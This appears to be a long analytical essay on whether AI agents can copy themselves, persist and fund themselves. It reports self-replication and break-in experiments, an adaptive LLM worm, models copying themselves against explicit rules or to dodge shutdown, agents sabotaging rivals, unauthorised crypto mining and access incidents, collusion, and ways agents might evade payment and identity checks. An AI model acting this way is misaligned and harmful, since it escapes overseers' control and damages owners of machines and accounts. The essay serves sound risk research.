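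The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 families. The scoring was generous, because a model got credit for a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of fifteen would get credit about half the time. How much this matters depends on what happens after a failed attempt. An agent that botches a server installation can start again, but one that fails to steal its own weights may alert the developer.

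The institute wanted the tests to show when a model was not dangerous, since a model that can't do the separate tasks probably can't replicate. It did not claim that a model able to do every task could also do them all in sequence.

Models did well at tasks with clear interfaces, such as renting a suitable server or sending cryptocurrency. They struggled to set up agents that would keep running and to get weights past realistic defences, and they failed the identity check completely. Some failures were hard to interpret because a model might report that it had finished when it had done nothing, or notice that the environment was simulated and refuse to continue. The scores may therefore understate what the models could do.

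Those scores are now largely out of date. Air and colleagues report that the institute's trend figures, published in December 2025, show success on self-replication tests rising from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. That is fast progress, but an overall score can rise even if agents still can't complete one essential step.

### Copying onto a machine the agent can already use

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence, but gave each agent the login details for the machine it was to copy itself onto. Their paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reports ten trials with each of 32 models. The original agent and its copy ran on one physical server in separate containers, which behave like separate computers. The researchers left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agent had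 to discover what was missing. A trial succeeded if the copy was running its own model and harness and answered a greeting.

Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best two each made a working copy in seven of ten trials. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. More capable models generally did better, but ten trials are too few to measure any one model's success rate precisely. Seven successes in ten is consistent with a true rate between about 40 and 90 percent.

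The essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* pointed out that an earlier experiment by the same team fell short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, although the agent had copied its weights and harness and adapted to errors. The team did not ask these agents to earn money or find a machine to run on.

But anyone who rents a server receives login details for it, so an experiment that supplies them is a fair imitation of what an agent would do after paying. It is much less like breaking into somebody else's computer.

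### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues removed that help in May 2026. In more than a thousand trials, their agents had to break into a server before copying a model onto it. The researchers still made the break-in easy. Each target ran one web application with a single planted flaw of a common, simple kind, and had no firewall or monitoring. The application also exposed login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do. The agents knew the target's address, and the target always had suitable GPUs.

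The published success rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures changes some of the results considerably:

| Model | Working copies, refusals excluded | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
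| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

The first set of percentages is the better measure of capability, and the second shows how often the same instructions produced a copy. Refusals by the Qwen models offer little lasting protection, because anyone with the weights can remove the safety training. The table is less reliable for comparing different companies' models, because the Claude and GPT models used a different harness from the Qwen models and copied Qwen's weights instead of their own.

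Between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, released less than a year apart, Anthropic's models became much better at moving enormous files and getting unfamiliar software to run. Opus 4 already gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the model's weights in only eight and got a working copy in two. Opus 4.5, released six months later, usually transferred the weights but seldom got the copied model to answer. Opus 4.6 did both in most runs. The planted flaws were so easy to exploit that these runs can't show whether the models also became better at breaking in.

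A lineage continues only if its copies make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19 percent on the first target, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. The researchers began each later stage from a saved copy that had worked, so at these rates an agent with only one attempt at each target would complete all three about once in a thousand runs. An agent that could keep trying would succeed much more often.

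The run that made three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes was a separate demonstration. It used the smaller Qwen3.6-27B on rented machines across three continents, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. An unbroken chain of copies is therefore possible, but one completed chain doesn't establish how often an agent would succeed.

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable GPUs, are reachable over the internet and contain a flaw the agent can use. They didn't test whether an agent could find such servers. The need for a usable flaw may be becoming less of an obstacle. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, can build complete attacks on its own.

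### A worm that thinks on its victims' computers

A conventional computer worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so owners can stop it by repairing the flaws it uses. WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, was a worm of this kind. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe a worm they built that works out a separate plan for each machine. They released it fifteen times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines in which they had planted common weaknesses.

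On average, the worm took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20, or about 62 percent of the network. The longest line of descent reached seven generations. The worm grew from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling roughly every day and a half on average, though any worm on a small network slows down as it runs out of vulnerable machines. By reading published security notices, the worm also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended.

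The worm's model was small enough to run on a single GPU, and earlier studies had treated such models as too weak for this kind of work. Guan and colleagues think these models fell short mainly because they lacked technical knowledge, which a harness could supply as needed. If they are right, tests that give a small model a basic harness may badly underestimate what someone with more skill could make it do.

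The worm could also run on machines without a GPU. When it captured a machine that had one, it installed the model there. Copies on weaker devices, such as cameras or sensors, sent prompts to that machine and carried out the instructions it returned. Several captured machines could run the model, so removing one would not stop all the copies. But if defenders found and removed every infected machine with a GPU, the copies on weaker devices would have no model to direct them.

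The researchers left out features that would have helped the worm hide and added others to contain it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the result as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can go unnoticed. Ordinary defences would still interrupt its spread: fixing flaws, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and dividing a network into separate sections. Because the worm can find another way in after a single flaw is fixed, defenders would need several of these measures at once.

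### Fifteen television boxes

Servers with good GPUs are scarce and their owners tend to watch them, whereas cheap household devices are plentiful and many never receive security updates. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the fifteen TV boxes on which Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model cost about $55 each, or $825 in total.

Bollinger and colleagues assume a price of $75 for five million tokens from a top model. At that price, the boxes' output of 0.39 tokens a second, or about 33,700 a day, would be worth 51 cents a day. A buyer would need about four and a half years to get $825 worth of inference from the boxes, even if electricity were free and tokens from this much weaker model were worth as much as a top model's. The boxes would take an hour and 25 minutes to write five long replies in a persuasive conversation, about 2,000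 tokens in total.

An agent that had hijacked the boxes wouldn't have to pay the 51 cents, and it could hijack more boxes. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports Zhou and Freeman's comparison with Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. Two million devices in groups of fifteen could run about 133,000 copies of the model.

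At the measured speed, those copies would together produce around 52,000 tokens a second, or 4.5 billion a day. That equals the output of about 900 of Bollinger and colleagues' very active agents, which is a lot of free computing power but not much for a population of 133,000. The real figure would probably be lower. The fifteen boxes in the experiment shared a local network, but few homes have that many, and devices in different homes would have to exchange data over slower connections.

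The researchers set up the TV boxes by hand, so that experiment didn't involve any copying. In their separate spreading test on imitation Android devices, GLM-5.2 had 39 successes out of a possible 40 across five trials. However, the devices accepted commands without a login, so it didn't have to get past any security.

GLM-5.2, which did the work, also didn't copy itself. It installed Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on each device, according to 华尔街见闻. Saxton quotes the researchers as concluding, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

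This work differs most clearly from conventional malware in its ability to cope with unfamiliar equipment. Installing a model on a Mac, a gaming computer and a small robotics board involves different software and different errors each time. A 9-billion-parameter model solved these problems on nearly every kind of hardware in the test. According to Zhou and Freeman, models with up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when doing them in sequence.

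Saxton saw the same trade-off between speed and reliability in a smaller test at home. A one-billion-parameter model, running on a board that cost less than a tank of petrol, produced about 13 tokens a second, more than thirty times the speed of the fifteen TV boxes. The researchers' larger model would not have fitted on the board. But when Saxton gave the small model a list of three devices it could control and asked it to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list, it issued the command anyway. The test used only six prompts on one evening, so it proves little in general. But a copying attempt involves dozens of commands in a row, and one invented device or file could ruin it.

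### Stolen machines and rented ones

Most of these experiments concern agents that break into other people's computers and so need no income. The poor results of agents that tried to run businesses therefore have little bearing on whether a worm could spread. But an agent that rents its machines has to earn enough to pay for them.

Air and colleagues put the rent for the single GPU that Qwen3.6-27B needs at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. This is less than the $75 a day that a very active agent might spend on a top model. But an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B would have to earn its rent with a much weaker model than the ones that lost money in Andon Labs' latest trial. It could rent more hardware to run a stronger open-weight model, but then it would have to earn more.

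An agent that breaks into machines to copy itself hardly needs a surplus, unlike the paying agents in the simple growth model, because each new copy costs it almost no money. Its growth depends on how many vulnerable machines it can find and how long it keeps them. The owner of an infected machine has a strong reason to remove it, and each repair leaves fewer machines to infect. By contrast, a hosting company may have no reason to look closely at an account that pays its bills on time, at least until somebody complains.

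Researchers have tested agents' ability to break into computers more realistically than their ability to pay for servers. RepliBench used simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible, and the Fudan team gave its agents access to the second machine. Agents have shown in separate tests that they can rent a server, install a model on it and start a copy. A harder test would require an agent to earn the money first, open the account itself and keep paying for the copy until the copy earned enough to cover its own costs.

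An agent could also combine the two methods by renting a few servers with GPUs and using them to direct copies on hijacked devices. Guan and colleagues' worm used machines with GPUs to direct copies on weaker devices in this way. The agent's earnings would have to cover only the rented servers. But the hijacked devices would become useless as soon as it missed a payment on those servers, so it would be as vulnerable to a frozen wallet as an agent that broke no laws.

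### Why exact copies do not evolve

Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that an agent that simply copies its weights does not evolve as bacteria and viruses do, although people who worry about self-copying agents often make that comparison. Bacteria and viruses become harder to kill as the survivors of each treatment multiply. This kind of evolution requires offspring to inherit differences that affect how successfully they reproduce. A copied weight file is identical to the original, so the copies that survive a takedown, perhaps because of a lucky choice of server, pass on nothing that would make their descendants better at surviving.

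Hintze tested whether language models could evolve by building tiny ones that reproduced less perfectly. Each model had learned to recite a short computer program, and running that program trained a new model to recite it. Because the models' output was partly random, it sometimes contained a mistake, which became a mutation in the next generation.

In the first version, between 14 and 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies. The others could not reproduce, because almost any change to a short program breaks it. Hintze then added comments to the program, which are text that a computer ignores. One model changed a word in a comment without harming the program, and all 20 of its offspring inherited the change. In later experiments, selection improved the models and adapted them to narrow tasks.

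Selection also tends to favour accurate copying, because most mutations are harmful. No living thing can copy itself perfectly, so some variation always remains, but a language model can reduce its copying errors to zero, which ends its evolution.

Hintze's evolving models had at most about 1.2 million parameters, while the smallest models that spread in Palisade's tests had tens of thousands of times as many. Scaling the method up would take a great deal of computing. When Hintze had a real model with 600 million parameters teach its offspring, each generation took billions of tokens and days of GPU time, and the offspring learned only part of what its parent knew. Hintze considers this kind of reproduction infeasible for large models at present. It would take less computing to copy the weights exactly and then train the copy a little further on text that varied between generations. Hintze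 discusses this method but did not test it.

Copies can also vary outside the weights, a possibility that Hintze's argument about exact copies leaves open. An agent's instructions, notes and tools are ordinary text, and it can change them before starting a copy. *Personality Self-Replicators* warned that agents made mostly of text files could evolve quickly for this reason.

According to 华尔街见闻, Zhou and Freeman had a 9-billion-parameter model try to install inference software on unfamiliar devices. When an attempt failed, a fresh copy of the model took over with the previous copy's notes, error messages and record of what it had tried. The first generation succeeded 45 percent of the time and later generations 61 to 84 percent, although the weights never changed. Letting the model consult Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, apparently because the small model couldn't work out what to ask.

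The agents passed on what they had learned in written notes, so the gains did not require natural selection among rival copies. This can work much faster than evolution, because one useful discovery can reach every copy that reads the notes. Mistakes can spread in the same way. The experiment covered only six generations and one kind of problem, so the gains may not continue over longer periods or carry over to problems such as finding customers.

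A lineage could also improve without evolving, by replacing its model. If an AI company released a better open-weight model, each copy could download it and keep its old notes and wallet. Until the lineage switched models, every copy would have the same weights and probably many of the same habits, so a method that detected one copy might detect the rest.

### Staying online while defenders remove copies

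The experiments have shown that an agent can make a working copy under favourable conditions, but they provide much less evidence about how long the copy would last. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, criticised earlier tests for often leaving out persistence and giving too little weight to practical limits such as paying for compute. The Fudan team reported cases in which an agent avoided shutdown, but the researchers had told it to do so, and the shutdown was staged, with nobody searching for the agent.

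Air and colleagues say defenders could look for large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new inference software and scans of the surrounding network. None of these proves there is an intruder, since companies that develop AI routinely move large models. The agents in the tests also transferred files in several ways and set up each copy differently, which would make a simple detection rule less reliable.

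Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour for those ten days would produce about 14 more copies, even at the 6 percent success rate from the third stage of the chain. This estimate assumes an endless supply of vulnerable servers with GPUs, but such servers are rare. It also assumes that an agent moving 100 gigabytes at a time would be as hard to notice as an ordinary intruder, who may need to move very little data.

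What happens after the first detection matters just as much. A security team that found one copy could study its instructions, trace the machines it had contacted and warn other companies. The surviving copies might change their behaviour, move elsewhere or carry on and get caught. A realistic test would therefore have to run for several rounds, letting defenders share what they learned and the agent respond. It would also need to record how long copies survive on average.

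The longest of these experiments was too short to provide it. Guan and colleagues ran their worm for a week at a time, but half of the intrusions in the detection figures went unnoticed for at least ten days.

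## Who or what would start such an agent

In most of the copying experiments, researchers either told an agent to copy itself or gave it a goal that required copies. Outside a laboratory, a person might launch a self-funding agent for profit, as an experiment or to commit crimes. An agent that a business had told to make money might start copying itself or turn to illegal work without anyone intending it. Or a model might set up a copy against the wishes of the company that built it. Self-funding agents need not be rogue, but the Hyperdimensional essay *On the Loose* predicts that at least some will be.

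### A person who gives up control

It isn't obvious why someone who launches an agent would give up the keys to its wallet. Even if Qu and colleagues are right that independence helps an agent last longer and earn more, the founder cares about how much of that money they receive. Suppose the agent earns the same surplus each day either way, and a founder who keeps control takes all of it. Giving up control for a 10 percent share then earns the founder more only if the agent lasts more than ten times as long. If the agent's wallet is fully independent, the founder gets nothing however long the agent lasts. Profit can therefore explain why someone would build an agent that pays its founder a share, but not one that keeps everything it earns.

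Builders' choices so far fit this reasoning. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which classifies projects that combine AI agents with blockchains, finds that they cluster around agents that assist people. Agents that pay for themselves with blockchain income fall in one of the emptiest parts of the classification. The survey calls this gap an opportunity, so the gap may be due as much to the difficulty of building such agents as to a lack of interest.

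A founder might also give up control to win customers' trust. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) describes agents that own their wallet keys and run in trusted execution environments, sealed parts of a processor designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing what is inside. People might be more willing to let an agent manage their money if its founder couldn't take the money. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the founder might still be able to stop the agent by shutting down the model or servers it relies on.

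Founders who act from curiosity or ideology don't need a financial return. Qu and colleagues add that if such a founder releases an agent with its own wallet, it may be hard to trace the agent back to them. One person with some savings and a strong belief in the idea would be enough, though $1,000 would buy only about 13 days of inference for a very active agent.

Criminals have more reason to stay in charge, because they usually want the proceeds. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes GTG-1002, a hacking group that used Claude for a cyber-espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude split the work into harmless-looking pieces and had other Claude agents carry them out. The agents did much of the work, but they were working for the group. A criminal would gain by giving up control of an agent only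 if the risk of being linked to it outweighed the lost income, or if the aim was to cause damage.

### A commercial agent that drifts

Some experimental evidence suggests that an agent might drift into crime because crime pays better. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where all of them bought at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct way to communicate, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

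An explicit agreement like this between real companies would usually be illegal, while matching a rival's published price often would not be. The private channel made collusion easy, but the agents needed only a profit goal to use it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, also report cases of leading models assisting fraud while acting as autonomous agents. Both findings suggest that an owner can't count on a model to refuse illegal work, though neither shows that an agent would choose to support itself through crime.

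In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) studied how agents behave when they need resources to keep running. They created 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents built on GPT or DeepSeek models, and ran each world for up to 25 days. An agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and stopped permanently when it ran out. Each day there were three cybersecurity puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could talk, vote, stand for office, work and give energy to one another. The standard instructions told them to survive, but not how to treat each other.

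In the 12 main worlds, the agents earned 944 units by solving 62 puzzles. This covered about a quarter of their running costs of roughly 3,840 units, and they lasted 11 days on average. They often responded by helping one another, and about 30 of their 86 transfers rescued an agent that couldn't have paid its next daily charge. In half of these worlds an elected agent decided who got the puzzles, and these leaders gave themselves more of the work than a random draw would have. One leader promised a puzzle in return for a vote, won, gave the puzzles to others and later admitted breaking the promise. Zhang and Shang confirmed only two such betrayals in all 24 worlds.

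In four more worlds, the researchers removed the instruction to survive. The agents still ran out of energy and rescued one another about as often. In another four, energy levels had no effect on the agents, and they made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds. The prospect of running out seems to have mattered more than the instruction, though four worlds is a small sample for each change. If the result holds elsewhere, a business couldn't prevent this kind of behaviour just by leaving "stay alive" out of an agent's instructions, because an agent that stops at a zero balance can't finish its work.

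The simulation provides much less evidence about drift into copying or crime, because the agents couldn't start another agent, look for outside customers or steal. They used the options they had, most of which were fairly harmless. A more direct test would let honest income run out while a staged opportunity for fraud remained available, and count how many agents took it.

### A model that acts against its developer's wishes

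Many well-known results are poor evidence of a model's propensity to copy itself without being asked, because the researchers came close to asking. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that the Fudan team's copying tests used prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes an older ChatGPT model that tried to copy itself to another drive after learning, in a simulation, that it was about to be shut down.

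Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested 21 models without telling them to copy themselves. That total counts some models twice because the researchers ran them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model acted as an online service on a cluster, a group of machines whose software can start or stop copies of a service on command. The researchers ran ten trials per model in each of two situations.

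In one task, too many requests were arriving, and the agent had to take "appropriate measures" to bring its load back to a healthy level. A human engineer would probably also have started more copies, which is the normal remedy. In the other, the agent's mission was to keep its service available, and its instructions warned that services might be scaled down to save resources. The researchers counted this task as complete only if the agent set up a separate deployment that would escape the cuts. The instructions didn't mention escape, but the goal gave the agent a strong reason to attempt it.

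Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. By "uncontrolled" they mean making more copies than the job required. Copying itself was more common still: in each situation, 18 of the 21 did it at least once. Fourteen made too many copies at least once under heavy load, and eleven did so under threat of removal. The results for five of the models show how much the situation mattered:

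| Model | Trials with too many copies, heavy load | Trials with too many copies, threat of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Of the five models, the one that showed the most restraint under heavy load was the most excessive when its service was at risk. A single test therefore can't establish that a model is safe or dangerous in this respect. These models are well over a year old, so the exact figures matter less than this reversal.

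A smaller experiment with four of the models comes closer to testing disobedience. The researchers added a rule to the heavy-load task that the agent must not consume or interfere with any cluster resources. Starting a copy would break this rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying altogether, and o4-mini went from nine trials in ten to two. Qwen3-32B still made copies in nine. In the paper's discussion, the researchers say the Claude models complied perfectly, but their results show that Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in all ten trials. The instructions were hard to reconcile, since the agent had to fix the overload without the obvious means, but two of the four models usually broke an explicit rule to finish the job.

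The researchers then told the agents that failure would lead to shutdown and replacement. For o4-mini, copying rose from two trials to three. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of self-preservation, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance.

All the copies stayed on a cluster where the agents already had permission to start them. The company-hosted models copied only their harness and settings. None of the agents had to find money or a new host.

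Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes behaviour further from what anyone had requested. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite one program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. They also disguised malicious code as a rival's work, and some of that code copied itself.

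The researchers ran the test 120 times for each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, in which the agents typically apologised, cleaned up and asked a person to decide. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. More capable agents weren't always gentler, since Mythos-class models often locked out their rivals before agreeing to a truce.

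Nobody asked the agents to write malware, but their instructions guaranteed a conflict and they had enough access to act on it. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, so the situation isn't far-fetched. However, the self-copying programs were weapons that contained neither the model nor its harness, so they didn't copy the agent itself. An agent that writes such programs might still be hard to remove from a machine.

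The best-known case outside a designed test involves ROME, an agent that a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training. According to the team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team at first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept returning, they compared the times with their training records and found that the agent had been running code when the traffic occurred. It had used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning it by doing calculations for a blockchain network. In another instance, it had connected to an outside computer in a way that could let someone bypass the company's defences.

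None of the agent's tasks called for mining or outside connections, so its behaviour was the least prompted of all these cases. The team describes it as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions lead to success. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects it to an older argument that powerful AI systems will pursue certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, whatever their final aim. But it is unclear how mining would have helped ROME complete a coding task. The team does not report how much was mined or who owned the wallet that would have received it. The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) overstates what happened, because the agent was still running on its developer's machines, at its developer's expense.

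Anthropic (2026) has disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the model might have had internet access, a rate of about one in 47,000. It later found the fourth in transcripts that the search had missed, so there may be others. Breaking into computers is a normal part of cybersecurity tests, so these models may have attacked the wrong target without wanting to escape. METR thinks models could start small rogue deployments inside AI companies, but these would be hard to keep going undetected, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

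### What the founder brings

How an agent is started affects what resources it has at first, and therefore which defences matter. A human founder can pass an identity check, open a bank account and pay the first bills. At $75 a day, $10,000 would cover more than four months of inference, enough time to try several ways of earning money. A founder could also launch many copies at once, so early bad luck would be less likely to end all of them. But the accounts would be in the founder's name, which would give investigators someone to look for.

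A commercial agent that drifts may already have working accounts, customers and a good payment history. A bank or hosting company would have little reason to suspect it, because the business behind it has passed their checks. But the business will be the first to receive the bills and complaints, and it can close the accounts as soon as it notices a problem. It might be slow to investigate if the agent's profits were rising.

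A runaway model has no money or legal identity, so it would have to rely on cryptocurrency, stolen computing power or somebody else's accounts. Cooperative AI Foundation reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that copies of Mythos 5 used accounts other agents had created on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A GitHub account is far easier to get than a bank account, but a check made only at sign-up wouldn't detect a later change of user.

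The model might instead persuade a person to sponsor it after it has started, as Truth Terminal did with its donor. Unlike an outside founder, it could also have access to its developer's computers, and perhaps to better weights than any the public can download. The developer is therefore in the best position to stop it early. In ROME's case, network monitoring caught the traffic before anyone knew that an agent was responsible. Once a runaway model was outside the developer's systems, identity checks would hinder it more than they would hinder a willing founder, who can pass them.

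## Safeguards on payments and money

A founder with a passport can open a bank account for an agent, but the agent still has to receive and spend money through other companies. Money may pass through several of them on its way from a customer to the agent, and then to whoever sells the agent computing power. Each company has different powers to stop a payment.

### Following one payment

Suppose a shop owner pays an agent $40 for a web page, and the agent spends $30 of that on inference. If the shop owner pays by card, the card's issuer can decline the payment or ask for confirmation. The money then goes to a payment company or freelance marketplace, which normally verifies its sellers. Xu notes that banks ask for government documents and that card networks require businesses to have a legal registration and a tax number. A company set up for the agent would still depend on human directors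 or beneficiaries. The payment company can hold the $40 for days, and the shop owner can dispute the charge weeks later.

A stablecoin payment gives different companies a chance to intervene:

| Stage | Card or bank payment | Stablecoin payment |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | Card issuer or bank can question or decline it | Exchange that sold the tokens can check the customer and refuse to send them |
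| Agent receives the money | Payment company or marketplace can verify the seller, hold the payout or close the account | Nobody has to approve the wallet, but the token's issuer may be able to freeze it |
| Agent pays for compute | Agent's bank or card issuer can decline it | Seller can refuse it, and the issuer can still freeze the tokens |
| Compute seller cashes out | Seller's bank can ask questions | Exchange can question or hold the deposit |
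| Something goes wrong | Customer can dispute the charge | Agent can send a refund, or some issuers can destroy the tokens and issue new ones |

Most checks on stablecoins happen where people exchange them for ordinary money. If the shop owner already holds stablecoins and the compute seller is willing to keep them, no exchange needs to handle the payment. Two US Treasury agencies, FinCEN, which fights money laundering, and OFAC, which enforces sanctions, call such transfers secondary-market activity. Their proposed rule, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), defines this as activity that involves the issuer only through the smart contract that runs its token.

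Few small businesses keep stablecoins to pay for web pages, so an agent that accepts only stablecoins loses many customers. It would need somebody's legal identity to accept cards. Identity checks for accepting cards can therefore reduce an agent's income even if it never applies for an account.

Payment delays can also do serious damage. Suppose a copy takes in $77 a day and spends $75, leaving the $2 surplus used in the simple growth model. If a marketplace holds every payment for 14 days, the copy needs $1,050 from another source to pay its first two weeks of bills. Suppose the marketplace also refunds the last 14 days of payments to customers when it closes the account. The copy would then have to last about 570 days, instead of 30, to pay for a new $60 copy. A business with a human sponsor could borrow to cover the same delay.

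### Names and suspicious patterns

When a customer of one exchange sends cryptocurrency to a customer of another, the "travel rule" requires the exchanges to pass on information identifying both people. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended this rule from banks to crypto companies in 2019. The rule helps investigators follow money between companies, but it does much less when a payment moves between two wallets whose owners hold their own keys, because no company collects their names.

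Banks and exchanges also monitor transactions for signs of crime and report suspicious ones. Between January 2015 and November 2025, FinCEN received about 55,000 reports that named a particular stablecoin, according to FinCEN and OFAC. A report alerts investigators to a payment but doesn't necessarily stop it. Over the same period, OFAC received about 5,800 reports of blocked property and 3,000 of rejected transactions that involved named stablecoins.

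An agent doing honest work might not look suspicious. Small payments would come in from customers and go out to hosting companies and model providers, as they do at any small online business. A bank could recognise the agent only by finding out that nobody was running the business, which it is unlikely to learn from payment records alone. An agent that made its money by fraud would be easier to notice, because its victims would complain to their banks.

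### Payment systems designed for agents

Qu and colleagues give two new systems, AP2 and x402, as examples of how machines could authorise and make payments without human involvement. This describes x402 better than AP2, which Google designed to prove that a person had agreed to the payment.

Google introduced AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, in 2025. It centres on the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised. If the user is present, the agent fills a shopping cart and the user signs for those items at that price. If the user will be away, they sign instructions in advance, such as a spending limit and a description of what to buy. If there is a dispute, the merchant and the bank can compare the purchase with the mandate.

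The mandate shows that someone with the right key approved the payment, but it doesn't by itself show who that person is. How well AP2 ties a payment to a responsible person depends on the payment method. With a bank card, the bank has already identified the customer. AP2 can also work with stablecoins, and then there may be no bank that knows who holds the key.

The crypto company Coinbase launched the payment protocol x402 in 2025, naming it after a little-used web status code, "402 Payment Required". An agent asks a website for something, such as an answer from a model. The site replies with a price and its wallet address. The agent signs a payment in stablecoins with its own key and repeats the request with the payment attached. The site, or a company acting for it, checks the signature, collects the payment and sends the answer. The agent needs no account and nobody has to give a name,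 though the company handling the payment can screen wallet addresses and refuse some.

Visa and Mastercard have built systems that let an agent shop with a cardholder's card. The agent receives a token, a substitute card number that the bank can restrict or cancel without replacing the card. Merchants can also check whether a request comes from an agent that the network recognises.

| System | What authorises a payment | Link to a responsible person |
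|---|---|---|
| Card networks' schemes | A token tied to a cardholder's account | Strong, because a bank has identified the cardholder |
| AP2 | A mandate signed by a user | Depends on the payment method |
| x402 | A signature from the wallet that pays | None required by the protocol |

The card schemes and AP2 mainly help people buy things through agents. An agent that supports itself also has to get paid, and a card token for buying things doesn't let it accept cards from customers. With x402, the same wallet can make and receive payments. That makes x402 the most useful of the three to an agent without a sponsor, but only for selling to customers willing to pay in stablecoins.

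### Can anyone disable an agent's wallet?

Qu and colleagues write that cryptographic wallets "cannot be disabled at the protocol level". This is true of the wallet, which consists of keys that nobody can cancel. But it protects the agent's money less than it suggests, because the money isn't stored in the wallet. The blockchain records how much money belongs to each address, and the keys only let their holder move it.

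Whether a company can freeze that money depends on its type. The Bitcoin network processes transfers directly, and no company can block an address from using it. Most stablecoins have an issuer that runs a smart contract recording how many tokens each address owns. FinCEN and OFAC explain that the issuer may be able to bar an address from using the contract. An agent whose address was barred would still have its keys and could still move any bitcoin it owned, but it couldn't spend the frozen stablecoins or exchange them for dollars.

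Tether and Circle can freeze the stablecoins they issue, USDT and USDC. Together, these coins make up more than 80 percent of the value of all stablecoins, according to Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*. Circle reserves the right in its terms to freeze USDC at what it calls "Blocked Addresses", according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026). In January 2026, Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company.

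An agent could avoid issuers by keeping its savings in bitcoin, but its bills would still be in dollars. A very active agent that kept a month's inference costs in reserve would need $2,250. If bitcoin fell by 20 percent, the agent would lose $450, or six days of inference. With a surplus of $2 a day, it would need more than seven months to earn that back. It might also have to convert its bitcoin into something its suppliers accept, possibly through an exchange that asks for identification.

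The claim is right about the wallet, but it is little help in judging whether the agent can pay its bills. A freeze also affects only the listed addresses, so if copies keep separate wallets, freezing one leaves the others usable.

### How quickly issuers act

Freezing an address is quick, but deciding to do it can take months. Circle freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to, according to its *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026). Tether is more willing to act on a request. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, lists police requests among the triggers for a freeze, often before any formal legal proceedings, along with sanctions and Tether's own analysis of suspicious transactions.

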